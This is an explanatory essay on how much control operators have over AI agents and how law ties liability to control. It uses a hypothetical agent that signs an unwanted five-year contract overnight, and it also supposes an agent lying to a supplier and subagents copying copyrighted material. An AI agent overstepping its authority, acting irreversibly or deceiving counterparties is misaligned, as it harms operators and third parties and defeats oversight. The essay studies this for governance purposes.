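# Measuring operator control over AI agents as a basis for responsibility

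## What it means to operate and control an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, in pursuit of a goal. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it, gives it goals and permissions, and can stop it. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "deployer" for nearly the same role. An agent can do harm directly, for example by making a wrong payment, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. When an agent injures somebody, much of the law that might apply depends on how much control the operator had, but "control" has several meanings, and an operator can easily have control in one sense and lack it in another.

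Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes systems in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". Under Anthropic's definition, the software already has a kind of control before we consider the operator's.

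*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a product only if it can do most of a task without continuous input, break a high-level goal into steps, change things in its environment, and cope with under-specified instructions. The last criterion matters most for responsibility, because software copes with a vague instruction by filling in whatever the operator left out. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes an agent as a language model joined to other software for planning, memory and tool use. An agent may also have the user's own credentials, which allow it to complete a financial transaction by itself.

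### Who stands behind an agent

A model developer trains the language model. A product builder, often a different company, builds software around the model and sells the result. "Developer" covers both. Nearly all of the thirty products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The operator configures the product and puts it to work. The agent may then harm a third party who had no say in any of this. On business platforms, Staufer and colleagues regard the agent as a joint product of builder and customer that neither fully controls, because the builder cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

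Suppose a firm of twelve people buys packaging for about £40,000 a year on a one-year contract. One evening its owner tells an AI agent to renew the contract with the supplier at the best price it can get. The agent has access to the firm's email, shared files and e-signature account. The owner switched off the product's option to approve contracts before signing months ago because it kept interrupting. Overnight, the agent negotiates by email, gets a 6% cut in the unit price, and signs a five-year deal with a minimum order 50% above the firm's current use. The deal comes to about £56,000 a year, or £282,000 in total. By the time the owner tries to back out, the supplier has hired a worker to fill the order, so someone outside the firm could lose out too.

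### The operator's means of control

Control begins with the choice of goal. Kolt cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a fast machine once it has started, they had better be certain they have given it the goal they truly want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says a common mistake is to leave out something one cares about, which the system may then push to an extreme. The owner mentioned price but left out length and volume. A human assistant might well have called to ask about the five years. Kolt notes that American agency law requires human agents to interpret their instructions reasonably and sometimes to seek clarification. Whether an AI agent stops to ask depends heavily on how its developers trained and configured it, so even this most basic means of control depends partly on people other than the operator.

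Operators also control an agent through its tools and permissions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent is able to do from how much autonomy an organisation allows it, and grades that autonomy on five levels. At the higher levels, the organisation relies less on supervising the agent as it runs and more on rules set beforehand. Singapore's government published guidance along these lines in January 2026. A summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, lists early limits on an agent's autonomy, tools and access to data. Such limits were probably the cheapest protection available to the firm in the example. A cap of one year and £45,000 on the e-signature account would have held however the agent interpreted its instructions.

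Approval comes later, when the agent has a specific action ready. Staufer and colleagues found that some coding agents require confirmation before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only at risky steps such as logging in and paying. Every request uses up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save the operator, which is why the owner switched the requests off.

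Watching an agent means following its actions, either live or through an interaction log, which is a timed record of instructions, actions, approvals and permissions. Ten of the thirty products gave detailed traces of the agent's actions, and six gave summaries of its reasoning. Five had a live "watch mode" for critical actions. None of these features would have helped an owner who was asleep, though a good log would help a court afterwards.

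Staufer and colleagues found that twenty of the thirty products documented a way to pause or stop the agent, while four that act autonomously documented none. With two of the browser agents, the user could not intervene between giving the instruction and getting the result. On some business platforms, customers could stop all their agents at once but not individual ones. These findings describe products at the end of 2025 and are based on public information rather than testing, so some products may have a stop button that isn't documented.

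Permanently shutting down an agent is harder than the term "kill switch" implies. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) distinguishes hard stops, which revoke the agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which remove its permissions or tools. A stop at one point may leave the agent active elsewhere. If a firm cuts off the agent's e-signature account, for example, the agent can no longer sign contracts but can still email offers to suppliers. Perez also separates the means of stopping an agent from the authority to do so. A bookkeeper may have the password but no authority over contracts. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but Perez objects that it doesn't specify who may use it or when.

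Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where somebody could in principle have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly technical capacity, whereas for informational and economic harms it was mostly legal authority. The 80% figure is a poor guide to how often stopping works, because a database of harms mostly contains cases in which nobody stepped in early enough.

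The last part of control is the ability to undo what the agent has done. *Separating Capability from Permission* gives a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository as an example of reversible actions, and commands to an industrial chemical process as an example of irreversible ones. A signed contract falls between the two, because the firm can undo it only if the supplier agrees or the terms allow it.

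### Four senses of control

With the example in hand, four things that people call control come apart.

The *right to control* is the legal or contractual power to direct how the agent acts, whether or not anyone uses that power. The firm had nearly all of this power, and throughout Monday night it kept the right to instruct the agent, restrict it or cancel the subscription.

The *capacity to control* is the practical ability to have changed what the agent did, given the time, information and tools available. This capacity can change from hour to hour. On Monday afternoon the firm could have prevented the deal by spending two minutes in a settings menu, but at 2.14 a.m., with the owner asleep and no alert set, it could do almost nothing. Anyone assessing an operator's capacity therefore has to specify the moment, because the choice of moment may decide the case.

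*Exercised control* is what the operator actually did to direct, approve, watch or stop the agent's actions. In this case, the operator only typed one sentence on a Monday evening.

*Causal responsibility* is the share of the outcome that a person's own decisions determined. The owner's decisions explain why an agent was free to sign something. They explain much less well why it signed for five years, which owes a good deal to the supplier's offer and to the way the developers built the agent. Small changes to the story move the four scores in different directions:

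| What happened | Right | Capacity | Exercised | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner gives one vague instruction and goes to bed | High | High on Monday, almost none at 2.14 a.m. | Low | Middling |
| The owner asks for five years to get the price down, then goes to bed | High | High on Monday, almost none at 2.14 a.m. | One decisive instruction, then nothing | High |
| The owner reads and approves a one-year draft, and a hidden software fault files a five-year one | High | Low | High | Low |
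| The builder's terms forbid changes to the bargaining rules, but the file sits unlocked on the firm's computer | Low over those rules | High | Low | Middling |

In the software fault row, the owner did everything one could ask of a careful operator but had hardly any influence on the result. Yet an investigator who measured control by counting approvals would rate that owner as the one most in control.

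### Responsibility and liability

Causal responsibility is about how an outcome came about. Moral responsibility is about whether it is fair to blame somebody for it, and legal responsibility is about whether a court or regulator can make somebody pay or otherwise answer for it. A person may have one without the others. For example, an employer can owe damages for an employee's mistake even if nobody would blame the employer for it.

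Contracts often settle in advance who bears a loss, so the supplier in the example would first rely on its contract. *New statement on liability for AI harms*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that under English law, claims where no contract applies are usually for negligence. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. Leaving an e-signature account uncapped might count as a breach. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness, so the precautions taken by the firm in the example would be no defence. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, based on the relationship between the two, as when an employer answers for an employee. Whether an AI agent can be treated like the employee for this purpose is contested. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential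 American summary of the common law which Kolt quotes, treats computer programs "at present" as instruments of the people who use them.

Lawyers working on these questions already assume that operators have limited control. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that explains how English law is likely to deal with new technology, drafted a statement on AI harms that defined AI as autonomous technology. According to *UKJT consultation*, a note by the law firm CMS, the drafters meant "autonomous" to include "a limited ability on the part of a user to control output". Under that definition, an operator can hardly claim to be surprised that their control is only partial.

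### Control as getting what one wants

All four senses describe a relation between an operator and an agent. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start instead from what people want to get done. They consider work on keeping AI systems within bounds essential but want to widen the discussion, so they define control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway. Dictating what other things do is at most a means to achieving those goals. They give the example of a farmer who has a good harvest but still goes hungry because they cannot cook.

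Their running example is a delivery company that sets routes and pays bonuses while its drivers decide how to drive. If the parcels reliably arrive, the company controls delivery but not driving. Control in this sense always belongs to a particular party at a particular level, and it is never absolute. It requires the ability to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with the conditions that arise; and subordinate goals that serve the higher ones. They distinguish the capacity a system *can* use from the capacity it *will* use in operation, so a powerful heater set never to run at full power counts only for the heat it will actually give. Goals can be misaligned even when everybody hits their targets. If the company pays drivers for each barcode scanned at an address, a driver can scan the code and keep the parcel.

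The packaging deal fails in the same way. The firm wanted packaging it could afford, but the agent delivered a low unit price, which was only a stand-in for that goal. In Chin and colleagues' sense, an owner who read every email and still ended up with this contract would not have been in control, while one who never looked but whose caps and instructions reliably produced sensible one-year renewals would have been. The practical lesson for operators is to spend less effort on supervising each step and more on the goal and the limits. The approval step that the owner switched off counts as a failed control loop only if no other control served the same purpose.

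Reliability is also a property of the whole set-up. Chin and colleagues accept that an operator can be in control of a goal and still fail to achieve it on a particular occasion. One bad contract is therefore weak evidence that the firm lacked control. Forty contracts renewed without problems under the same settings would be evidence that the firm had control, and a history of near misses would be evidence that it didn't.

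The definition fits less well with liability. Chin and colleagues wrote about people and societies losing control to AI, not about who should pay damages, and they measure whether operators get what they want. Their measure leaves out the supplier's new worker. A firm that configures its agent carelessly also has less control in this sense, so if less control meant less liability, firms could reduce their liability by being careless. The definition seems more useful as a standard to hold operators to (did this firm have a set-up that would reliably do what it intended?) than as a reason to reduce what they owe.

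People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about who should be held responsible. Some hold that each party's liability should depend on how much control it had, so that a party would pay less for harm it could not have prevented. Others would hold operators liable for the harm their agents do, however much control they had, because they chose to run the agents. A third group argues that developers have the control that matters, because they shape how an agent behaves before any operator uses it, and would hold them liable instead. A fourth view would require, before any harm occurs, that someone always keep enough control over an agent to be fairly held responsible for it.

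## How existing law ties liability to control

Courts have long tied liability to control, but they have meant different things by it. An employer can control an employee without ever giving an instruction. Minnesota courts found that a drunk man asleep in his car, in his own parking space, was in control of the car even though police later could not start it. A government that pays, arms and trains a rebel army may not control it, at least for the purpose of holding the government responsible for the army's crimes. The packaging firm is a good case for testing these rules because it kept the right to control the agent all night but lost the ability to do so before the night ended.

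### Employees and contractors

American lawyers call an employer's vicarious liability respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It covers only wrongs that employees commit in the course of their jobs, and it generally does not apply to people who hire independent contractors. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, a chapter of an online law textbook, illustrates the difference with two people working in a shop. The owner sets the clerk's hours and pay and tells the clerk how to do the job. The electrician who comes to fix the lights sets their own hours and fees, brings their own tools and decides how to do the work.

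Whether someone is a worker's employer depends on the right to control how the person works. Under the *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* (1958), an older edition of the summary of American common law that Kolt quotes, a master is someone who "controls or has the right to control" a worker's physical conduct on the job. The right to control is therefore enough, even if it is never used. An owner who leaves an experienced clerk alone for ten years is still the clerk's employer, because the owner could change how the clerk works at any time.

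Section 220 of that Restatement lists ten factors for courts to weigh. The first is how much control the agreement allows over the details of the work. Most of the others are indirect evidence of control: whether the worker has a distinct occupation, whether people in the area do such work under direction or as unsupervised specialists, how much skill it takes, who supplies the tools and the workplace, how long the job lasts, and whether pay is by time or by the job. Courts also consider whether the work is part of the employer's regular business, whether the employer is in business at all, and what relationship the two sides believe they have. Because that belief counts, firms have a reason to choose their contract labels carefully.

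Courts have no formula for combining these factors. The Arkansas court in *Blankenship v. Overholt* (1990) considered all the circumstances together and explained that a contractor becomes a servant once the employer goes beyond "certain limits" in directing the work. The Fourth Circuit, applying West Virginia law in *Ashley Blankenship v. Necco, LLC* (2019), emphasised "power over the process, not just the outcome". New York courts look at control over either the results or the means, according to *Respondeat superior* (2024), a note on a law blog. Whether control over results is enough could matter for AI agents, because their operators usually specify a result without directing the process. A jury generally decides when the facts are disputed, as a Missouri appeals court held in *Ben Bargfrede and Sara Bargfrede v. American Income Life Insurance*.

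Even a genuine employer is not liable for everything an employee does. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge said that a master would not be liable for a servant who was "going on a frolic of his own". A delivery driver who stops for coffee between drops has made a minor detour, and the employer is still liable if the driver hits somebody. Borrowing the van for a weekend at the seaside is a frolic, so the employer would not be liable for an accident on that trip.

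Under section 228 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, conduct is within the scope of employment if it is of the kind the employee was hired to perform, happens substantially within the authorised time and place, and serves the employer at least in part. If the employee intentionally used force, the employer must also have had some reason to expect it. The District of Columbia still follows this version, as its highest court confirmed in *Trump v. Carroll* in 2023. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) replaced it with a simpler rule in section 7.07. Employer-Employee Law's *Section 24 Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2008) attributes the change to the older edition having spread the topic over too many similar but not identical sections. Under the new rule, employees are within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or otherwise act subject to the employer's control, but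 not when they follow an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve the employer at all.

The Arizona Supreme Court adopted section 7.07 in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012). An employee on a long assignment away from home had injured Engler while driving back from dinner. The employer had sent the driver to that town but did not control the driver's evenings, so it was not liable.

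Strictly, none of this applies to the packaging agent. A claimant who relies on respondeat superior has to prove that the employee committed a wrong, such as negligence, and software can't commit one because it is not a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, add that a legal agency relationship needs consent and a shared understanding between two legal persons. The supplier's main claim would be in contract anyway, where the issue is authority. Under Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent's apparent authority can bind a principal if something the principal did leads the other side to reasonably believe the agent has authority. If courts extend this rule to software, a firm that lets an agent use its email and e-signature accounts has given its supplier a fairly good reason to believe the agent has authority.

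A court could still apply the employment test by analogy. Suppose that, to get its discount, the agent had falsely told the supplier that the firm was opening a second site, and the supplier hired its new worker because of this. If a human purchasing assistant had made the same false statement, it might well be a tort. Several facts point towards employment. The firm could direct every detail of the agent's work, it supplied the accounts and files, and buying packaging is part of its ordinary business. But the product's builder supplied the skill and sells the same agent to many other customers, which makes the agent more like an independent contractor, such as an electrician. The firm probably still looks more like an employer, since it could have changed the agent's instructions at any time.

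The lie would probably fall within the scope of the job too. The owner assigned the renewal, and lying to get a better price is still a way of doing that job, though a bad one. If the agent had spent the night speculating in cryptocurrency with the firm's money, a court would have more trouble, because the line between a detour and a frolic depends partly on whom the employee meant to serve. Software has no personal interests to serve, so a judge would need some substitute for the employee's purpose, such as the goal recorded in the interaction log.

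The supplier might do better to sue the firm for its own negligence. Under section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third), a principal is liable for negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. Open Casebook gives the example of hiring a pizza courier known to enjoy driving blindfolded. This claim depends on exercised control, so the owner's decision to switch off the approval step would be central. However, courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses like the supplier's.

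### Vicarious copyright infringement

American courts extended the employer's rule to copyright and made the control requirement stricter. A defendant is vicariously liable for someone else's infringement if it profits directly from the infringement and has the "right and ability to supervise" the infringer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). The defendant doesn't have to know about the particular infringement. Courts have used the rule against the owner of an entertainment venue where musicians performed songs without permission. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), excerpted in Open Casebook's *Week 11*, the US Supreme Court described the wrong as profiting from infringement "while declining to exercise the right to stop or limit it".

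An employer needs only the right to control a worker to be liable, but vicarious liability for copyright infringement also requires the practical ability to control the infringer. The file-sharing service Napster had both. It had reserved the right to close users' accounts, and it could search its own index for the titles of copyrighted songs. In 2007 a federal appeals court found that Google, whose image search linked to websites with pirated photographs, had neither. Google had no contract that let it stop those websites from copying, and it could not take them offline. Its software also could not compare every picture on the internet with every copyrighted one.

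Mukherjee and Chang cite the Google ruling to argue that an AI agent's independence can defeat vicarious liability altogether. In their hypothetical, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches subordinate agents, the ScraperBots, which copy copyrighted material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the software, and the user did not choose what to copy. According to Mukherjee and Chang, the user may also lack the right and ability to supervise what the agents did on their own.

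They similarly argue that, in agency law, a principal has less direct control over an agent that finds its own route to a goal. A companion article, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), describes research agents that choose the means while people choose the ends. Since the employment test depends largely on control over the manner and means of the work, an operator's lawyer could use this description to argue that the operator lacked such control.

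The argument seems weak when applied to most operators. Google could not control strangers' websites, but CreatorBot's user can close CreatorBot, restrict its access or cancel the subscription, so the user's position is much closer to Napster's. Employees also choose how to do their work. A hospital can be liable for its employed surgeons even though no manager could guide their hands during an operation, because an employer needs only the right to give instructions, and the surgeons' independence in practice does not remove that right.

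Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents, but their reason suggests that operators have more control. Employers manage people through incentives and penalties, while APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of one another, can limit what a software agent can do. They consider such limits arguably stronger than the discipline that law imposes on human agents.

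Mukherjee and Chang's argument is stronger where a product launches subordinate agents without telling the user. They cite commercial tools in which these agents work without approval for each action. A user of such a tool may keep the legal right to stop the copying but have no practical way of noticing it. Because copyright liability requires the ability to stop the copying, the law could then produce the gap they describe, which their proposal is meant to close.

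Control is also only half of the test. In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), the US Supreme Court overturned a verdict against Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Record companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement in roughly two years. In that time, Cox had cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had found Cox liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement and awarded $1 billion.

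The vicarious claim had failed on appeal because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and did not profit directly from the copying. The Supreme Court declined to review that part. On contributory liability, it held that a provider must intend its users' infringement, not merely know about it. A provider shows that intent by encouraging infringement or by offering a service tailored to it. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users do.

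Suppose the packaging agent had copied a subscriber-only report on packaging prices and emailed it to the supplier to argue for the 6% cut. Assuming a court accepted the agent's copying as infringement, the firm had the right to stop it and, on Monday afternoon, the ability. It is much less clear whether that ability still counts after the owner gave it up before going to bed. The discount might be a direct enough benefit. The agent's builder looks a lot like Cox if it charges a flat subscription.

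### "Actual physical control" of a vehicle

Many American states punish drunk people for being in "actual physical control" of a vehicle, whether or not they drive it. In *State v. Fleck* (2010), police found a man asleep in the driver's seat of his car, in his assigned parking space outside his home. The keys were in the centre console, and there was no sign that he had recently driven. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he was close to the controls and had the means to set the car in motion, even though it failed to start when police tried it later.

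This defines control purely as capacity, because legislators wanted police to be able to arrest drunk drivers before they hit anybody. Other courts have worried about punishing people who sensibly sleep it off. In *Atkinson v. State* (1993), Maryland's highest court reversed the conviction of a man asleep in a lawfully parked car with the engine off, even though the key was in the ignition. It told judges to consider whether the person was using the car as a shelter or was likely to drive it, based on factors such as the engine, the headlights and the position of the key. British law has a comparable offence of being "in charge" of a vehicle, with a defence for people who can prove they were not likely to drive while over the limit.

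The *Fleck* approach probably fits the packaging firm best on Monday afternoon, when the agent was idle, its signing account had no limit, and one sentence would set it going. Fleck, too, could have started something dangerous but had not, and on this approach a legislature could penalise the Monday configuration before any contract went wrong. The approach would also suggest that the owner was in control all night if a phone beside the bed had an app that could halt the agent. That analogy is a bit loose, because the owner had already started the agent and had an unused ability to stop it. Automated-vehicle laws have had to revisit who counts as the driver, and drink-driving law does not address machines that start themselves.

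### Governments and armed groups

International law has two rival tests for when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group outside its own forces. The stricter one comes from the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court found that the United States had financed, trained, equipped and helped organise the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. American officials had also helped choose targets and plan operations. But the court refused to treat the contras' abuses as American acts, because that would have required Nicaragua to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, such as laying mines in Nicaraguan ports.

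Thirteen years later, the appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found this too demanding. In *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999), it had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were acting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which would make the war in Bosnia international and bring further rules into force. The chamber held that "overall control" is enough for an organised group with a chain of command. The state must pay for the group's military activity and help to organise, coordinate or plan it, but need not order any particular act. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the chamber still required specific instructions or later public approval.

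In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice kept to its own effective control test, although it accepted that overall control might be suitable for classifying a war as international. It therefore found that Serbia was not responsible for committing the genocide at Srebrenica, but was responsible for failing to prevent it, because Serbia had considerable influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it.

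These tests give different results for the two versions of the packaging story. An owner who asked for a five-year contract to get the price down directed the act that caused the trouble, and would meet both tests. The owner who asked only for the best price chose the goal, supplied the accounts and could set the rules. That resembles overall control, but it falls short of effective control over the decision to sign for five years. Under the 2007 judgment, this owner could still be responsible for failing to prevent the five-year term, even if agreeing to it was not the owner's act.

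### Commanders

Command responsibility makes military commanders and other superiors criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. The superior must have known of the crimes, or have had reason to know, and must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Control means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes, and a formal title without that ability is not sufficient. In the *Čelebići* case, named after a prison camp in Bosnia, the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, without requiring proof that he had been formally appointed. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had considerable influence in the area but not enough authority over the camp.

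A court may expect less of a commander who is far from his troops. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, sent troops into the Central African Republic, where they committed murder and rape. The International Criminal Court convicted him, but in 2018 its appeals chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority thought that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country, and had not properly considered what was feasible before faulting him for measures he didn't take.

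At 2.14 a.m. the packaging firm's owner had almost no material ability to prevent anything. But a commander's duty continues after the crime is over. Suppose the owner read the signed contract at breakfast on Tuesday and waited until Friday to raise it, by which time the supplier had hired its worker. A civil rule modelled on command responsibility would probably excuse the owner for Monday night but hold them responsible for the three-day delay. Records and alerts would also matter under such a rule, because an owner who had chosen not to receive any might be unable to plead ignorance.

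### Thresholds and degrees

| Doctrine | Sense of control | Threshold or degree | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability | Right to control how the person works | Threshold | Full damages for wrongs within the scope of the job |
| Vicarious copyright infringement | Right and capacity to stop or limit the infringer | Threshold, plus direct profit | Liability for the infringement |
| Actual physical control | Capacity, even if unused | Threshold | Criminal conviction without any accident |
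| State responsibility, effective control | Exercised control over the particular operation | Threshold | The group's acts count as the state's |
| State responsibility, overall control | Exercised control over the group's general activity | Threshold | In *Tadić*, the war counted as international |
| Command responsibility | Capacity to prevent or punish | Threshold, plus knowledge and a failure to act | Criminal conviction |
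| Comparative fault | Mostly exercised control and causal responsibility | Degree | A share of the damages |

Judges often weigh degrees of control, as they do with the ten factors in section 220, but their decision is nearly always yes or no. If a worker barely counts as an employee, the employer is still liable for the full damages, not a share of them. Thresholds are easier to apply, and they spare the court from quantifying something as vague as supervision. But they also mean that small differences near the line have large effects, so parties have good reason to arrange their affairs to fall on the side that favors them.

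Mukherjee and Chang mention an early compromise in Roman law. A master could let an enslaved person trade with a separate fund, the *peculium*. The master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, but liable for other dealings with the fund only up to its value. In the packaging firm's case, such a rule would limit the supplier's claim to the sum the owner had put at the agent's disposal. This would have greatly helped an owner who had set a £45,000 cap, but not one who had left the account open.

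Modern law makes liability a matter of degree mainly through comparative fault, in which a court divides damages among the people whose wrongdoing contributed to the harm, including the claimant. Mukherjee and Chang cite sections 7 and 8 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability (2000), under which each person's share depends on the nature of their risky conduct and how strongly it is connected with the harm.

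In the example of the false claim about a second site, suppose the supplier lost £20,000 on its new worker and can recover financial losses. A court might assign 50% of the responsibility to the firm for leaving the agent unsupervised, 30% to the builder for selling an agent prone to lying (perhaps through product liability), and 20% to the supplier for hiring based on one email. The firm would owe £10,000 and the builder £6,000, and the supplier would bear the remaining £4,000. In places with joint and several liability, the supplier could collect all £16,000 from the firm, which would then have to seek £6,000 from the builder.

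The factors do not mention control by name. Control matters because people with more of it usually have more opportunities to be careless, and because their choices usually have more effect. But the owner who read and approved a one-year draft, before a hidden fault caused a five-year one to be filed, exercised a lot of control and might bear no share of the liability. Comparative fault therefore gives only limited support to the idea that liability should rise and fall with control. It gives little support when a party's liability is vicarious, because under section 13 of the same Restatement an employer takes on the employee's whole share, however loosely it supervised the employee.

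To divide fault for AI more systematically, Mukherjee and Chang would have courts draw a graph of the people, companies and agents involved, and give each link a light, moderate or heavy weight. The weights depend on the goal somebody gave the system, the harm that was foreseeable and the safeguards in place. In the CreatorBot case, a developer who ranked speed above legal compliance and ignored warnings in its own tests gets a heavy weight. A user gets a light weight for innocently asking for a market report, but a heavy one for telling the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. The packaging firm's vague instruction alone might deserve a light weight, and switching off the approval step would add to it.

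The graph would help a court set out its evidence, but it doesn't supply the weights, which Mukherjee and Chang leave to the judge or jury. They are much less hopeful in their companion article, where they argue that human and machine contributions can become too entangled to separate, and that tort law would be better off replacing such inquiries with strict liability or no-fault schemes. *Operational Agency* presents the graph as the more conservative option, which would make inquiries into fault workable again. Whether it can do so depends on how much design documents and logs show about who influenced what.

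## The view that liability should rise and fall with control

Comparative fault divides damages by each party's degree of fault, but it accounts for control only indirectly. Some researchers and legislators would base liability directly on control, so that the more a party could have done about an AI agent's harmful act, the more of the loss it should bear.

### Fairness and prevention

The fairness argument is that people should answer for what they could have changed. One packaging owner asked for a five-year deal, while the other approved a one-year draft before a hidden fault changed it. The supplier might lose the same amount in both cases, but few people would think the two owners equally answerable.

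The prevention argument is about incentives. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, in *Position*, ask "Who is best able to prevent harms?" Suppose a default limit on contract length, which customers can't add themselves, would cost the agent's builder £5,000 and save suppliers £20,000 a month across all the builder's customers' deals. If the customers pay for the losses, the builder has little reason to add the limit, unless customers start choosing agents for their limits. If the builder pays, the limit pays for itself in about a week. But only the owner knows that the firm can't use 50% more packaging, so the owner also needs a reason to tell the agent.

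Both arguments concern the capacity to control, and both make most sense when applied to the time when somebody could still have taken a precaution. For the owner, that was Monday afternoon, so being asleep at 2.14 a.m. is a poor excuse even if one accepts that liability should follow control.

### Five levels of autonomy

The most direct attempt to build a scale is *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, which the European think tank Interface published in April 2025 with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It grades agents by the range of their functions, who decides when and how they act, and which tools and environments they can access. It divides the people involved into developers and users, who are roughly the operators in this example. Developers would often be jointly responsible, because a victim can rarely tell which of several companies caused the problem.

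Here is how packaging agents of increasing independence might fit the scale:

| Level | What the packaging agent does | Who mainly bears liability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fills in a renewal form with the owner's figures | User |
| 2 | Compares prices on request and drafts an email | User |
| 3 | Negotiates, but asks before making each offer | User, perhaps with some shift to developers |
| 4 | Plans and runs the whole negotiation, within built-in checks | Shifting to developers |
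| 5 | Notices that the contract is expiring, negotiates and signs | Mainly developers |

The entry for level 3 is vague because the proposal is inconsistent. Its summary says responsibility starts to move to developers at levels 3 and 4, while its main text leaves liability with users up to level 3. Interface also uses the levels to decide where strict liability might be suitable. It finds little case for strict liability at levels 1 to 3, where agents have a limited range of actions. At level 4, suitability depends on whether checks such as sign-off for transactions reduce the risk enough, and at level 5 the risk may be high enough to justify strict liability.

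The agent in the example is hard to place on the scale because it waited for an instruction, which suggests level 4, but nothing stopped it from signing, which suggests level 5. If the owner had left the approval step on, it would have been at level 3 or 4. If the scale were applied mechanically, the owner could therefore shift the loss towards the builder by changing one setting. Interface rejects that result and argues that users should remain answerable for choosing an agent and overseeing it. That seems right, but it means a court couldn't determine what the owner owes from the level alone and would still have to decide whether switching off approvals was reasonable.

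The scale is more useful for the narrower question of what reasonable care requires. An owner who reviews every offer should notice a five-year term, while an owner who delegates the whole negotiation should set limits beforehand. The scale could also affect what companies build. Interface expects that if level 5 agents faced a higher standard of care, developers might prefer to sell level 3 or 4 agents with explicit approval points.

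A higher level need not mean less liability for the operator, though. *Separating Capability from Permission* treats the level an organisation allows as a reflection of how much accountability it is willing to assume. On that approach, a firm that lets an agent act at the top level has accepted more responsibility for it. The two scales would rank most agents similarly but assign liability to different people.

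### The self-driving car Acts

Interface modelled its proposal on British law. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* covers compensation, and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers authorisation and criminal liability.

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim without anyone having to prove carelessness. A car is driving itself if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. According to the Act's official notes, the driver can then "effectively become a passenger". The insurer can recover its money from anyone else who is liable for the accident, such as a manufacturer. The legal scholar James Goudkamp writes that these rules have been in force since April 2021.

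The person in the car still has some duties. If an accident happens entirely because they carelessly let the car start driving itself when it was inappropriate, the insurer owes them nothing for their own injuries but still pays other victims. An insurer can also reclaim money, as far as the policy allows, from a policyholder who made forbidden changes to the software or ignored an update they should have known was critical to safety.

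The 2024 Act adds a self-driving test. The maker must have designed the car to travel autonomously, and the car must be able to do so safely and legally in particular places and circumstances. A car travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. If a car passes, the government can authorise it, and a company known as the authorised self-driving entity takes general responsibility for keeping it up to standard.

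Some authorised cars will need a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who is in a position to take control but isn't controlling it. While the self-driving feature is on, section 47 of the 2024 Act protects this person from prosecution for the way the car drives. The immunity doesn't cover the person's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge could still commit a drink-driving offence, much as Fleck did in his parked car. Journeys without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems.

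The car may sometimes ask the user to take over. Section 7 of the Act requires regulations aimed at ensuring the user can perceive this request and has enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, give another alert when time runs out, and deal safely with a user who hasn't responded. The user's immunity ends with the handover period, except for offences that result from the car failing in that last duty. A packaging agent built this way would send the five-year offer to the owner's phone, ask for an answer by 10 a.m., and leave the contract unsigned if no answer came.

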